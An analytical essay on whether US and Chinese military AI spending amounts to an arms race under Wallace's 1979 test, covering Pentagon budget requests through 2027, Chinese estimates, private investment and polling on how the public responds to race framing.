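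The AI+ policy is weak evidence against a quick Chinese reaction to American rhetoric. The State Council wrote about international public goods a month after the White House wrote about winning, though officials had presumably drafted most of the policy by then. A proper test would use only documents about AI and compare how Chinese planners responded to American statements that came with new restrictions and to those that led to no action, such as speeches at congressional hearings. If planners also hardened their language or plans after the speeches, the talk itself would be the more likely cause.

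## State spending set against the arms-race claim

An arms race in the strict sense requires states to spend money on it, as Britain and Germany did when they raced to build battleships before the First World War. Officials in Washington, Beijing and Brussels all write about a contest over AI, but critics of the arms-race frame have asked how much money is behind it, and until 2025 states spent very little on military AI. In April 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress for enough money to change that, but by early December most of it looked unlikely to arrive, at least by the route the White House had planned.

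### Wallace's test

In 2019 the researcher Heather Roff wrote that the arms-race framing "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". Paul Scharre of CNAS quoted her two years later and made a fuller case against the framing. He repeated his think tank's comparison of AI to electricity, and argued that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology by adopting it across the whole economy. Britain and Germany industrialised early and more than doubled their output per head between 1830 and 1890, while Russia's grew by 7 percent. Military power followed this economic growth.

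This can't settle the matter alone, because states can race to build weapons out of a general-purpose technology, as they did when they put engines into tanks and bombers. So Scharre also applied a numerical test from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace. Under Wallace's definition, an arms race requires all of the following:

- Two or more countries raise military spending abnormally fast at the same time.
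- They do so because of military competition with each other, and not for domestic reasons.
- Their foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other, and their capabilities are roughly comparable.

Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 percent, sometimes reaching 20 or 25. Scharre granted that the United States and China arguably depend on each other and are comparable in the way Wallace required, but he thought AI clearly did not meet the spending requirement. Bloomberg Government estimated that American defence spending on AI research and development was $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of a defence budget of more than $700 billion.

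Scharre still held this view in an October 2025 podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez. The published summary puts AI at roughly 1 percent of the US defence budget and describes the rivalry with China as an "adoption competition", won by whichever military learns to use the technology well.

Wallace asked how fast military spending was growing, but Scharre's 0.7 percent is AI's share of one year's budget. A country could spend that share on AI whether or not it was in an arms race. Applying Wallace's test requires choosing what to measure and finding its growth rate.

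### The AI lines or the whole budget

The Pentagon's AI request rose from about $0.8 billion in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The yearly growth rate is:

- growth over three years: 1.8 / 0.8 = 2.25
- growth per year: 2.25^(1/3) ≈ 1.31, or 31 percent

Even after inflation, that is well over twice Wallace's threshold. But $1.8 billion was only about 0.2 percent of the $909.6 billion the Pentagon received in 2024, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2025). Over roughly the same period, the Pentagon's whole budget, excluding emergency money that went mostly to Ukraine and Israel, grew from more than $700 billion in 2020 to $842.3 billion in 2024. That is less than 5 percent a year, and inflation offset nearly all of that growth.

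Spending on items that the Pentagon labels as AI passes the test easily, but total spending fails it. Testing the AI items separately has some merit, because people usually name arms races after a weapon, and Britain and Germany could have raced in battleships while cutting their armies. But spending on almost any new technology starts near zero and grows by more than 10 percent a year for a while. The Pentagon's first purchases of email software would also have passed, though nobody considers them part of an arms race.

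A fairer measure is how much the AI lines add to the growth of the whole budget:

contribution to growth = increase in AI spending / previous year's total budget

Between 2021 and 2024 the AI request rose by about a third of a billion dollars a year, which added about 0.05 percentage points to the annual growth of a budget of at least $700 billion. Raising a military budget's growth from 5 percent to Wallace's 10 percent would have taken increases a hundred times as large.

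Analysts evidently disagree about what counts as AI, since Bloomberg Government's figure of $5 billion for 2020 is about six times the Pentagon's own request for 2021. But multiplying the contribution by six still gives only 0.3 percentage points, so Scharre was right about those years by any reasonable definition of AI.

### The 2027 request

Total American defence spending then rose sharply. For fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, the Defense Department requested $961.6 billion and called this a 13.4 percent increase (11.8 percent if the 2025 figure includes that year's emergency money). Congress provided $1,009.1 billion, 17 percent more than the department received in 2025.

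Nearly all of the increase came from about $150 billion in a single bill, which Republicans passed through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority. The regular budget rose by 1 percent, less than inflation.

The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) sets out a total of $1,450 billion, a 44 percent increase. It includes $58.5 billion for AI and for the command systems that link the armed services, of which $46 billion would go on government-owned AI data centres and related computing. A further $54 billion would go on autonomous and remotely operated systems, compared with $13.4 billion in the 2026 request. The budget request introduces the plan for the data centres with the words "To win the AI arms race".

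Reported totals for the drone money vary because officials group it differently. The Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026), a set of briefing slides, gives over $74 billion for drones and defences against them, which Bloomberg Government rounded to $75 billion. The $54 billion also includes remotely piloted aircraft that may use little AI. Scharre told Rodriguez that most drones in Ukraine are remotely controlled.

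Together, the AI and autonomy requests come to $112.5 billion, or 7.8 percent of the total, about eleven times the share that Scharre reported for 2020. Their contribution to growth is even more striking. Spending on autonomous systems would have risen by $40.6 billion, and the $46 billion for AI infrastructure appears to be almost entirely new. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* found that the procurement part of it had no funding in 2025 or 2026, so it has no growth rate, since the calculation would divide by zero. The two increases come to $86.6 billion:

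86.6 / 1,009.1 ≈ 8.6 percentage points

The proposed spending on AI and drones alone would have taken the Pentagon most of the way to Wallace's threshold. The budget of one small office, the Defense Autonomous Working Group, would have grown about 240-fold in a year, from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. If Congress had approved the increase, the argument that the sums were too small would no longer have held.

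### What Congress is likely to fund

Most of this money depended on another reconciliation bill. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) assigns $102.5 billion of the bill to AI and autonomy, made up of $53.6 billion for drones, $46 billion for AI infrastructure and $2.9 billion for other AI projects. House appropriators called the funding plan "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. On 5 December 2026 the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that the bill would probably not pass. Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* reports that he still hopes to reach $1.5 trillion through "different vehicles".

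Without that bill, AI spending would look much as it did when Scharre spoke to Rodriguez. The AI request without the $46 billion is $12.5 billion, or $9.6 billion if the other AI projects were part of the same total. Either figure is about 1 percent of the $1.1 trillion regular request. Autonomous systems would still get about $14.8 billion, a tenth more than in the 2026 request.

The Senate Appropriations Committee moved nearly $69 billion of the one-off requests into the regular budget, mainly for munitions, fighter aircraft and missile defence, according to its summary, *Defense, 2027*. It added $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group and $2 billion for defences against drones, which together contribute about half a percentage point of growth. The AI data centres don't seem to be among the items it kept.

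Without reconciliation, the Pentagon's whole budget would be roughly $1,093 billion. The committee's bill provides $1,072.7 billion of that, and a separate bill for military construction and housing would add about $20 billion if the 2026 request is a guide. The total would be 8 percent more than in 2026, or about 5 percent more after inflation of 3 percent, which is almost exactly the growth Wallace considered normal.

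| What is growing | Years | Growth per year, before inflation | Above 10 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's AI request | 2021 to 2024 | 31% | yes |
| Request for autonomous systems | 2026 to 2027 | 303% | yes |
| Whole Pentagon budget | 2025 to 2026 | 17% | yes |
| Whole budget, full request | 2026 to 2027 | 44% | yes |
| Whole budget, Senate committee's bill | 2026 to 2027 | about 8% | no |

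One-off funding makes single-year growth rates misleading. Using the Senate committee's figure, the Pentagon's budget grows by an average of about 12.6 percent a year from 2025 to 2027, or a little over 9 percent after inflation, which is just under the threshold and nearly twice the normal rate. Wallace measured outlays, the money governments actually spend, while all these figures are permissions to spend. The Pentagon will spread the 2026 windfall over several years, so its outlays should rise more smoothly than the budgets in the table.

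*Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026) reports that an independent think tank has drawn up four fallback budgets of between $1.05 trillion and $1.15 trillion. The largest matches Trump's regular request, which includes about $50 billion for defence work outside the Pentagon. If the fallback budgets also include that work, the Pentagon's own budget would grow by at most 9 percent.

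Wallace also required that rivalry cause the growth, and the American evidence for this is mixed. The Defense Department lists deterring China among its main aims, and it buys bombers and submarines largely with China in mind. But the $350 billion that depended on reconciliation also included $29.9 billion to repair barracks and other buildings. A good deal more would have refilled munitions stocks, which the Senate committee says proved too low during American operations in 2026. Those operations were mostly against Iran.

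The level of spending also matters to people who compare the present with the Cold War. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* calls the bill the largest annual regular defence budget in American history, adjusted for inflation, but puts it at only 3.22 percent of GDP, substantially below the Cold War average. Wallace's test does not depend on the level of spending, so a country that doubles a small budget passes more easily than one that has spent heavily for decades.

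### The Chinese half of the test

An arms race takes at least two countries, and the evidence on China is much weaker. Beijing announced defence budget increases of 7.2 percent in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Chinese prices hardly rose in those years, so real growth was about the same, which is above Wallace's normal rate but below an arms-race rate. Most Western analysts think the official budget leaves out a lot of military spending, but if the hidden part grows at the same pace as the rest, the official growth rate is still accurate.

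China's steady 7 percent growth in spending also doesn't look like a response to American budgets, which were flat in real terms until 2025 and then jumped. If the two countries were reacting to each other, one would expect Chinese spending to grow faster over the next few years.

Estimates of Chinese spending on AI itself are old. In 2019 researchers at CSET checked press reports that the Chinese government was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI. They estimated that public spending on AI research was a few billion dollars in 2018, and were more confident that it was not tens of billions. Bloomberg Government found about the same amount for the Pentagon alone two years later. In 2021 another CSET team used published contracts to estimate that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That was under 1 percent of China's announced defence budget,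 very close to the American share at the time.

Both estimates predate ChatGPT, the chip controls and the latest five-year plan, so they can't show whether Chinese military AI spending has since jumped. It has probably grown a good deal. But the claim that the two countries are in an AI arms race today depends on a current figure for that spending, and nobody outside the Chinese government seems to have one.

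### The missile gap and the German bomb

*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes two cases in which Americans rushed to build a weapon because they overestimated a rival's effort. In one, in the late 1950s, leading American experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles and might use its lead for blackmail or a surprise attack, so they pushed for a rapid build-up. In 1961 an American intelligence estimate found that the Soviet Union had four such missiles, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. The army and navy had doubted the "missile gap", but others had sidelined their view.

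The wartime atomic bomb is a harder case. Many of the scientists who urged the United States to build one feared that Germany would get there first. In June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash program because his armaments chief and physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, and he needed the materials and workers elsewhere. According to the Bulletin's account, the American scientists were right to press ahead given what they knew, but better intelligence could have spared the United States the expense, which was 0.4 percent of GDP in 1944. It could also have delayed the Soviet bomb, which Soviet spies sped up by stealing American secrets.

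These cases support critics of the arms-race frame, since CSET's 2019 work made the same kind of correction. The missile gap also shows why one side's spending is a poor test of whether a race exists. An analyst looking at American missile budgets in 1960 would have seen a race, but most of the Soviet missiles those budgets were meant to counter did not exist.

However, two cases chosen because they were mistakes can't show how often such fears are wrong. Overestimating a rival is a common error, but so is underestimating one. The Soviet Union, for example, tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, years before American intelligence expected it to.

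Both errors may be more likely with AI than they were with missiles, because satellites can count launch sites but can't show how good a model is. The Bulletin cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who points out that a government can fake progress in AI fairly easily and that its rivals might then waste money trying to match a capability that doesn't exist.

The Manhattan Project's share of the economy, 0.4 percent by the Senate committee's figure, would be around $130 billion in today's American economy of about $33 trillion. The full 2027 request for AI and autonomy came close to that, at $112.5 billion. About a fifth of the request does not depend on reconciliation.

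### Private money

Companies spend far more on AI than any ministry of defence. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, reports that large American cloud companies invested more than $300 billion in data centres and other infrastructure in 2025. That is over 160 times the Pentagon's AI budget request for 2024 and about five times its request for 2027. It is about 1 percent of the American economy, more than twice the Manhattan Project's share.

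Scharre accepted that including private spending would make the totals much larger, but thought this weakened the case for an *arms* race, because most of the money does not go into weapons. A company that builds a data centre to sell office software is competing with other companies for profit.

One objection is that states may now compete through their companies. Chatham House's account of "patriotic tech" describes AI companies and armed forces becoming dependent on each other, with firms such as Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic pursuing defence contracts. Investors put more than $48 billion into private defence companies in 2025, much of it into makers of AI and autonomous drones. The Pentagon gives its staff commercial AI models through its GenAI.mil platform, so it benefits from research it did not fund. It also has authority to lend up to $200 billion to companies in strategic industries,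 which lets a fairly small public budget steer a lot of private money.

This objection is partly right, because the Pentagon's AI budget is a bad measure of how much AI the American military can use, and it becomes a worse measure as the models improve. But the companies don't simply act for the state. Bego mentions the Pentagon's recent public dispute with Anthropic as a sign of how risky close ties can be for a company. And if private capital is counted, Wallace's test no longer works, because nobody has established a normal rate of growth for data centres. The $300 billion is evidence of intense competition between companies, which the competition frame describes well and the arms-race frame does not.

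Bego notes that investors increasingly doubt that private spending on AI will pay off, and that governments may feel pressure to support the market for strategic reasons. If governments did support it, taxpayers would be paying for the data centres, and the figures for state investment would change very quickly.

### What a budget line misses

A second difficulty for Scharre's argument is that governments hide AI spending inside other programmes. A fighter jet's budget may include target-recognition software that isn't labelled as AI. Some programmes are also secret. The department asked for $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence" in 2027 and gave no details outside classified documents.

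AI spending hidden inside other programmes greatly affects a count of AI budget lines but hardly affects a test of total spending. If the Pentagon spends an extra billion dollars on AI inside the F-35 programme, the total still includes it. Wallace's version of the test, which uses total spending, is therefore more robust than Scharre's because the analyst doesn't have to decide what counts as AI. However, it can't show what the money is for.

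The more serious problem is that AI can change warfare without costing much. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), written for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, describes the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which helped planners choose more than 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours in February 2026. In tests, a 20-person cell using Maven worked as fast as a 2,000-person cell had in the 2003 Iraq war. The 2027 request for Maven and a related targeting network is $2.3 billion, or 0.16 percent of the total. By contrast, a navy that wanted twice as many battleships had to pay roughly twice as much.

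So a small budget share doesn't show that military AI is unimportant, and Scharre doesn't claim that it does. But it does mean that a spending test could miss a dangerous competition. Two countries could each hand over more of their targeting to software because the other was doing so, while both budgets grew at 4 percent a year. Scharre warns of something close to this, which he calls an "arms race in speed". He uses "arms race" in the biologists' sense, in which predators and prey keep adapting to each other, and says the race in speed leaves neither side better off and humans with less control.

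### A race without a finish line

Arbel and Tokson challenge the arms-race framing on different grounds. They think state spending on AI buys very little lasting advantage, because knowledge about AI leaks. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of training their models on more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, obtained through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On this view, an American company that speeds up also speeds up its Chinese competitors.

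They also consider the best argument for a lasting lead, that one country's AI might start to improve itself and pull ahead of everyone else's. They doubt this because adding computing power usually brings diminishing returns, and chips, factories and electricity would then limit progress. They say China added more generating capacity in 2024 than the whole American grid has. (This looks wrong, because the figure Ritchie Torres gave the House committee, a little over 400 gigawatts, is far below the American grid's capacity.) Even a country with a large lead in AI would face its rival's nuclear weapons, many of which can't be reached through computer networks.

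These are good reasons not to race, but weak evidence that no one is racing. Arms races don't usually have finish lines. Britain and Germany could have gone on building battleships indefinitely, and Scharre himself describes an arms race as countries spending ever more for little or no net advantage. If AI knowledge leaks as fast as Arbel and Tokson say, two governments that spent heavily on AI would be in a typical arms race.

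Their argument works better against the word "race" as American officials use it, to mean a contest with a prize for the winner. Späth defends that use only for the United States and China. He writes that AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post" for them, since the best models, the most computing power and the most talent will help decide which of them dominates. Other countries, he argues, can get good enough AI without building the best models, so most governments that think they are in the race are pursuing the wrong goal.

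Späth's distinction is useful, and it fits the European documents, where the stated hope is to be one leader among several. But he also describes a "rubber-band dynamic", in which free, open models catch up with the best ones within months. If second-tier states can catch up this way, China presumably can too, and a contest in which the loser catches up that quickly isn't first-past-the-post. He allows that the pattern may not last, because companies are trying harder to stop others from copying their models. His claim about the two superpowers seems to depend on those companies succeeding.

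### How much of the 2021 argument survives

Spending so far supports Roff's and Scharre's point about general-purpose technology. Most AI spending is still civilian and private, and even the Pentagon's largest AI request was for data centres that could run either payroll or targeting software.

The claim that military AI spending is too small to count as an arms race was right in 2021 and still right in 2025. Since April 2026 it has been right only because Congress hasn't approved the money the Pentagon requested. The claim is now much weaker, because the administration has shown what it wants to spend. Critics who still quote 0.7 percent, or even 1 percent, should add that the Pentagon asked for nearly 8 percent.

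Scharre's description of the whole defence budget needs the most revision. He wrote when American spending was growing at an ordinary pace, so he had no need to test the description closely. American spending rose by 17 percent in 2026, mostly for reasons other than AI, so Wallace's threshold for the United States is no longer enough to support the argument. The argument now depends on the slower growth of China's spending and on doubt about whether rivalry is driving the American increase.

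Scharre's warning about safety doesn't depend on any of these numbers. He thinks the two countries face a security dilemma that could push armed forces to field AI before testing it properly. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. To meet a funding deadline, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition that later contributed to a crash that killed 19 people. No foreign rival was hurrying them, which suggests that militaries can cut corners even without a race, and that Pete Hegseth's order to accept "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed is worrying even if China is spending no more than it says.

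## How the public responds to the frame

Most Americans want the United States to lead in AI, and most also worry that China might. But they don't necessarily accept what officials and companies ask for in the name of the race. When pollsters make people choose between beating China and keeping safety rules, most choose the rules. Researchers have done much less work on whether hearing race language changes people's minds.

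### Wanting to lead

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 members of RAND's nationally representative American Life Panel. Respondents rated how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in AI development and use, from 0 ("unimportant") to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest"). Thirty-seven percent chose 10 and 72 percent chose 6 or more. Asked how concerned they would be if China became the leader, 38 percent chose 10. Roll Call used a figure from the survey when it compared politicians' talk of an AI race with public opinion.

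RAND concluded that the public sees AI as a must-win contest and appears to agree that winning should be "a top national priority". But the questions didn't compare AI with any other priority, so they can't show that the public considers it a top one. The scale also included some of the framing, since anyone who gave the top mark had to agree that leadership was "critical to U.S. national interest", whether or not they would have used those words.

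Fewer people expressed strong support when the question was worded more plainly. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults conducted from 22 to 28 June 2026. Respondents rated how important it was for the US to be "the world's leader" in developing AI, on a labelled five-point scale. In Pew's detailed results, only 22 percent said "extremely important", 21 percent said "very" and 34 percent said "somewhat". Together these make 77 percent, close to RAND's 72, so the two surveys may agree more than their headlines suggest. They differ on how many people feel strongly, which is where the choice of scale matters most. Republicans (54 percent) were much more likely than Democrats (34 percent) to say "extremely" or "very", and people over 64 were more than twice as likely to do so as people under 30.

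Answers to questions about losing the race are just as sensitive to wording. Verasight's *A majority worry about other nations winning the AI race* reports a survey of 1,509 Americans from 30 July to 4 August 2025. About 60 percent were at least somewhat concerned about "foreign nations winning the AI race", and 30 percent were not concerned. That November, Morning Consult polled 1,978 registered voters for TechNet, the technology industry's lobby group, asking how concerning it was that "adversaries of the United States, like China" could be winning. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) reports that 69 percent were concerned and 20 percent were not. The words "adversaries" and "China" probably account for some of that gap, though the samples and answer scales also differed.

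Many people don't have a firm view of who is ahead. In the TechNet poll, 48 percent said the United States was leading the race and 25 percent said China. Seven months later, Pew Research Center found that 12 percent thought the United States was ahead, 36 percent thought China was, and a third were unsure.

### Choosing between China and safety rules

None of these questions includes a tradeoff, but other pollsters have asked people what they would give up. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, describe a 2025 Gallup survey of US adults, run with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on technological competition. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters from 12 to 15 December 2025. POLITICO's *Poll* (May 2026) gives separate results for Trump voters who identify with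 his MAGA movement and those who don't.

| Poll | Careful option | Fast option | Chose careful | Chose fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, all adults | Keep rules on safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% | 9% |
| Balara, registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks to the US | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80% | about 20% |
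| POLITICO, MAGA Trump voters | Make AI safe and well regulated, even if China develops faster | Develop AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards | 42% | 42% |
| POLITICO, other Trump voters | Same | Same | 54% | at most 46% |

The Fox question favors caution the most, because voters could choose it without giving anything up. The Gallup question includes a drawback, slower development, but no rival. POLITICO's question is the fairest of the three because each option has a drawback, one of which is China moving ahead.

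These surveys don't establish how much naming China changes Republicans' answers. In the Gallup survey, 79 percent of Republicans wanted to keep the rules, while between 42 and 54 percent of Trump voters chose safety in POLITICO's, so naming China may make a large difference. But a Republican could agree to keep the rules without wanting new ones. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 people in February and March whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, without mentioning a trade-off. Sixty-five percent said yes, including 53 percent of Republicans. Against that baseline, naming China hardly changes Republicans' answers. A pollster would have to ask the same people the same question with and without China to tell which comparison is right.

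Voters as a whole seem to prefer stricter AI rules even if that means losing the lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports on a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters, conducted from 3 to 7 April 2026, in which a majority wanted stricter regulation even if it might cede America's lead to China. Republicans were less keen, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports much the same from a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, whose members fear that AI will take their work. An earlier poll, from June 2024, also found this preference, with 75 percent of voters in each party favouring a careful approach over racing ahead, as TIME reported.

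Poll sponsors on both sides can still strongly influence results through the options they offer. Technology companies often argue that a patchwork of state laws would help China. TechNet offered voters either a single national policy or "50 individual states mandating their own", and 71 percent chose the single policy. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, included a middle option in a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. Half wanted states to regulate until Congress acts, 20 percent wanted states to set their own rules indefinitely, and 16 percent wanted to bar states from regulating. Most of TechNet's 71 percent presumably wanted a national law, rather than an absence of state laws in the meantime.

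### How much hold the frame has

Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has traced how companies use the race story, argues that it has little influence on the public, though whether he is right depends on what counts as influence.

Most respondents to the Gallup survey believed that countries are competing over AI, but few were willing to drop safety rules to win. In the survey, 85 percent agreed that global competition for the most advanced AI was already under way, and 79 percent said it was important for America to have more advanced AI than other countries. Only 9 percent chose speed over safety rules.

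The two views sit together in the same heads. If everyone answered both questions, the smallest possible overlap between the 79 percent who want the lead and the 80 percent who want the rules is:

79 + 80 − 100 = 59 percent

At least 59 percent of American adults wanted both leadership in the AI race and regulation of AI. A poll that finds support for one therefore doesn't show that people oppose the other.

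Wanting the United States to lead in AI may have little to do with rivalry. RAND found that people who knew more about AI rated American leadership as more important, after adjusting for sex, education and age, but were no more worried about China leading. Its researchers suggest that many Americans want the lead because they see AI as a promising technology. Those people might want the United States to be good at AI just as they want it to be good at medicine.

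The security version of the frame can also make people want more rules. In AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026), a survey of 1,023 likely voters on 18 June, two-thirds put keeping powerful AI from America's adversaries ahead of faster innovation, and 21 percent put innovation first. Someone who fully accepts the idea of a race with China could give the majority answer. But the word "security" doesn't always increase support. In the earlier AI Policy Institute survey, 71 percent supported mandatory safety testing before release, while 59 percent supported federal national-security testing. Support for the national-security item was 16 points lower among Democrats and 7 points lower among Republicans. The two items differed in other ways, so the label may not explain the whole gap.

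Support for working with other countries also persists among people who want their own country to win. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* found that Americans who rated US dominance in AI as very important, and disliked the prospect of Chinese dominance, still trusted multinational and public-private bodies most to oversee advanced systems. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries, including China, in which people judged invented policies whose features varied at random. On average, they preferred safety to innovation and international to national rules. The preference for international rules was strongest for military AI, even though the arms-race frame gives people the most reason to distrust such rules there.

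None of this measures how much people care. Dan Cassino, who runs the Fairleigh Dickinson University poll, told Roll Call that the race with China might make data centres "more palatable" to Republicans. But he noted that politicians had offered a similar bargain over the war in Iran, asking voters to accept higher energy prices in return for national security, and that voters mostly weren't persuaded.

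### Two early experiments

Polls show what people think after years of hearing about an AI race. To measure the effect of the race framing, researchers must show it to some people and not to others. The two best-known experiments of this kind predate ChatGPT.

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial intelligence*, report a survey of 2,000 American adults that included an experiment on messages about an arms race. As GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* sets out, everyone first read that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning" between the United States and China. One group read nothing more. Each of the others read a short news article with one of these messages:

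- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official.
- The arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said whether they agreed that America should invest more in military AI even if that worsened the arms race, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages. On average they weakly agreed with both. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, so people's views on investment barely predicted their views on cooperation.

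Only the Musk article had a clear effect. It reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent, while the nationalist article changed little. This suggests that warnings about a race move people more than calls to win one, but the Hawking article carried the same warning and had no clear effect. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons, and at least one would pass the usual 5 percent test by chance about a quarter of the time, even if none of the articles had an effect.

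The experiment also cannot show how the arms-race frame affects people, because the comparison group had already read that an arms race was beginning. It tested what to say to people who have just heard that.

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff studied politicians instead. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports that in late 2021 they worked with an AI think tank to send each of more than 7,300 state legislative offices one of six emails, chosen at random. Each email contained a story, expert information or only background on the think tank, and presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. One story was about competition between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about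 social impacts are just as important*).

The Schiffs counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked a link or registered for or attended a webinar. Stories raised engagement by 34 percent over the background emails, and expert information raised it by 28 percent. These are relative increases, so if 100 in every 1,000 offices had engaged with the background email, 134 would have engaged with a story. The competition and ethics frames were equally effective in both parties.

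That result counts against the idea that tying a proposal to China is enough to get it through. But a click shows interest rather than agreement, and state legislators don't make policy towards China. Members of Congress, who do, might have responded more to the competition emails.

### Experiments since 2025

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in 2025 or 2026 that directly tests whether race language lowers support for regulation or international agreements, which is strange because many critics of the frame worry that it does.

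The closest evidence is *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a pilot with 42 participants on how a scenario of AI-driven national conflict affects beliefs about the future. The average estimate of the chance that the United States and China would both pause AI development at some point rose from 13 to 19 percent, and the estimate for a joint international project rose from 13 to 20 percent. With so few participants, shifts of that size could easily be noise. The pilot measured what people expected, which may differ from what they would support.

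*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, which tested short messages about AI's environmental impact on 2,142 Americans. Positive messages lowered support for regulating AI. Messages about an AI race might work in the same way, or people might have heard them so often that one more has no effect.

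Some pollsters have asked the same question before and after making the China argument. In a poll from 2024 or earlier by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, support for the fastest AI development rose from 19 to 33 percent, still a minority, after people considered the threat of China leading. TechNet repeated its question about a single national policy after about a dozen items, most of them arguments for one and several about China or other adversaries. Support rose from 71 to 75 percent. People who answer a question twice in one survey can often guess which way the pollster wants them to move, so both increases probably overstate the effect.

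A proper test wouldn't be hard to run. One group would read a neutral paragraph about AI, and another would read the same paragraph with the arms-race frame added. Both would say whether they supported mandatory safety testing and an agreement with China. If 65 percent of the neutral group supported safety testing, the researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point drop. The total of about 3,000 is fewer than Pew Research Center surveyed in one week in June.
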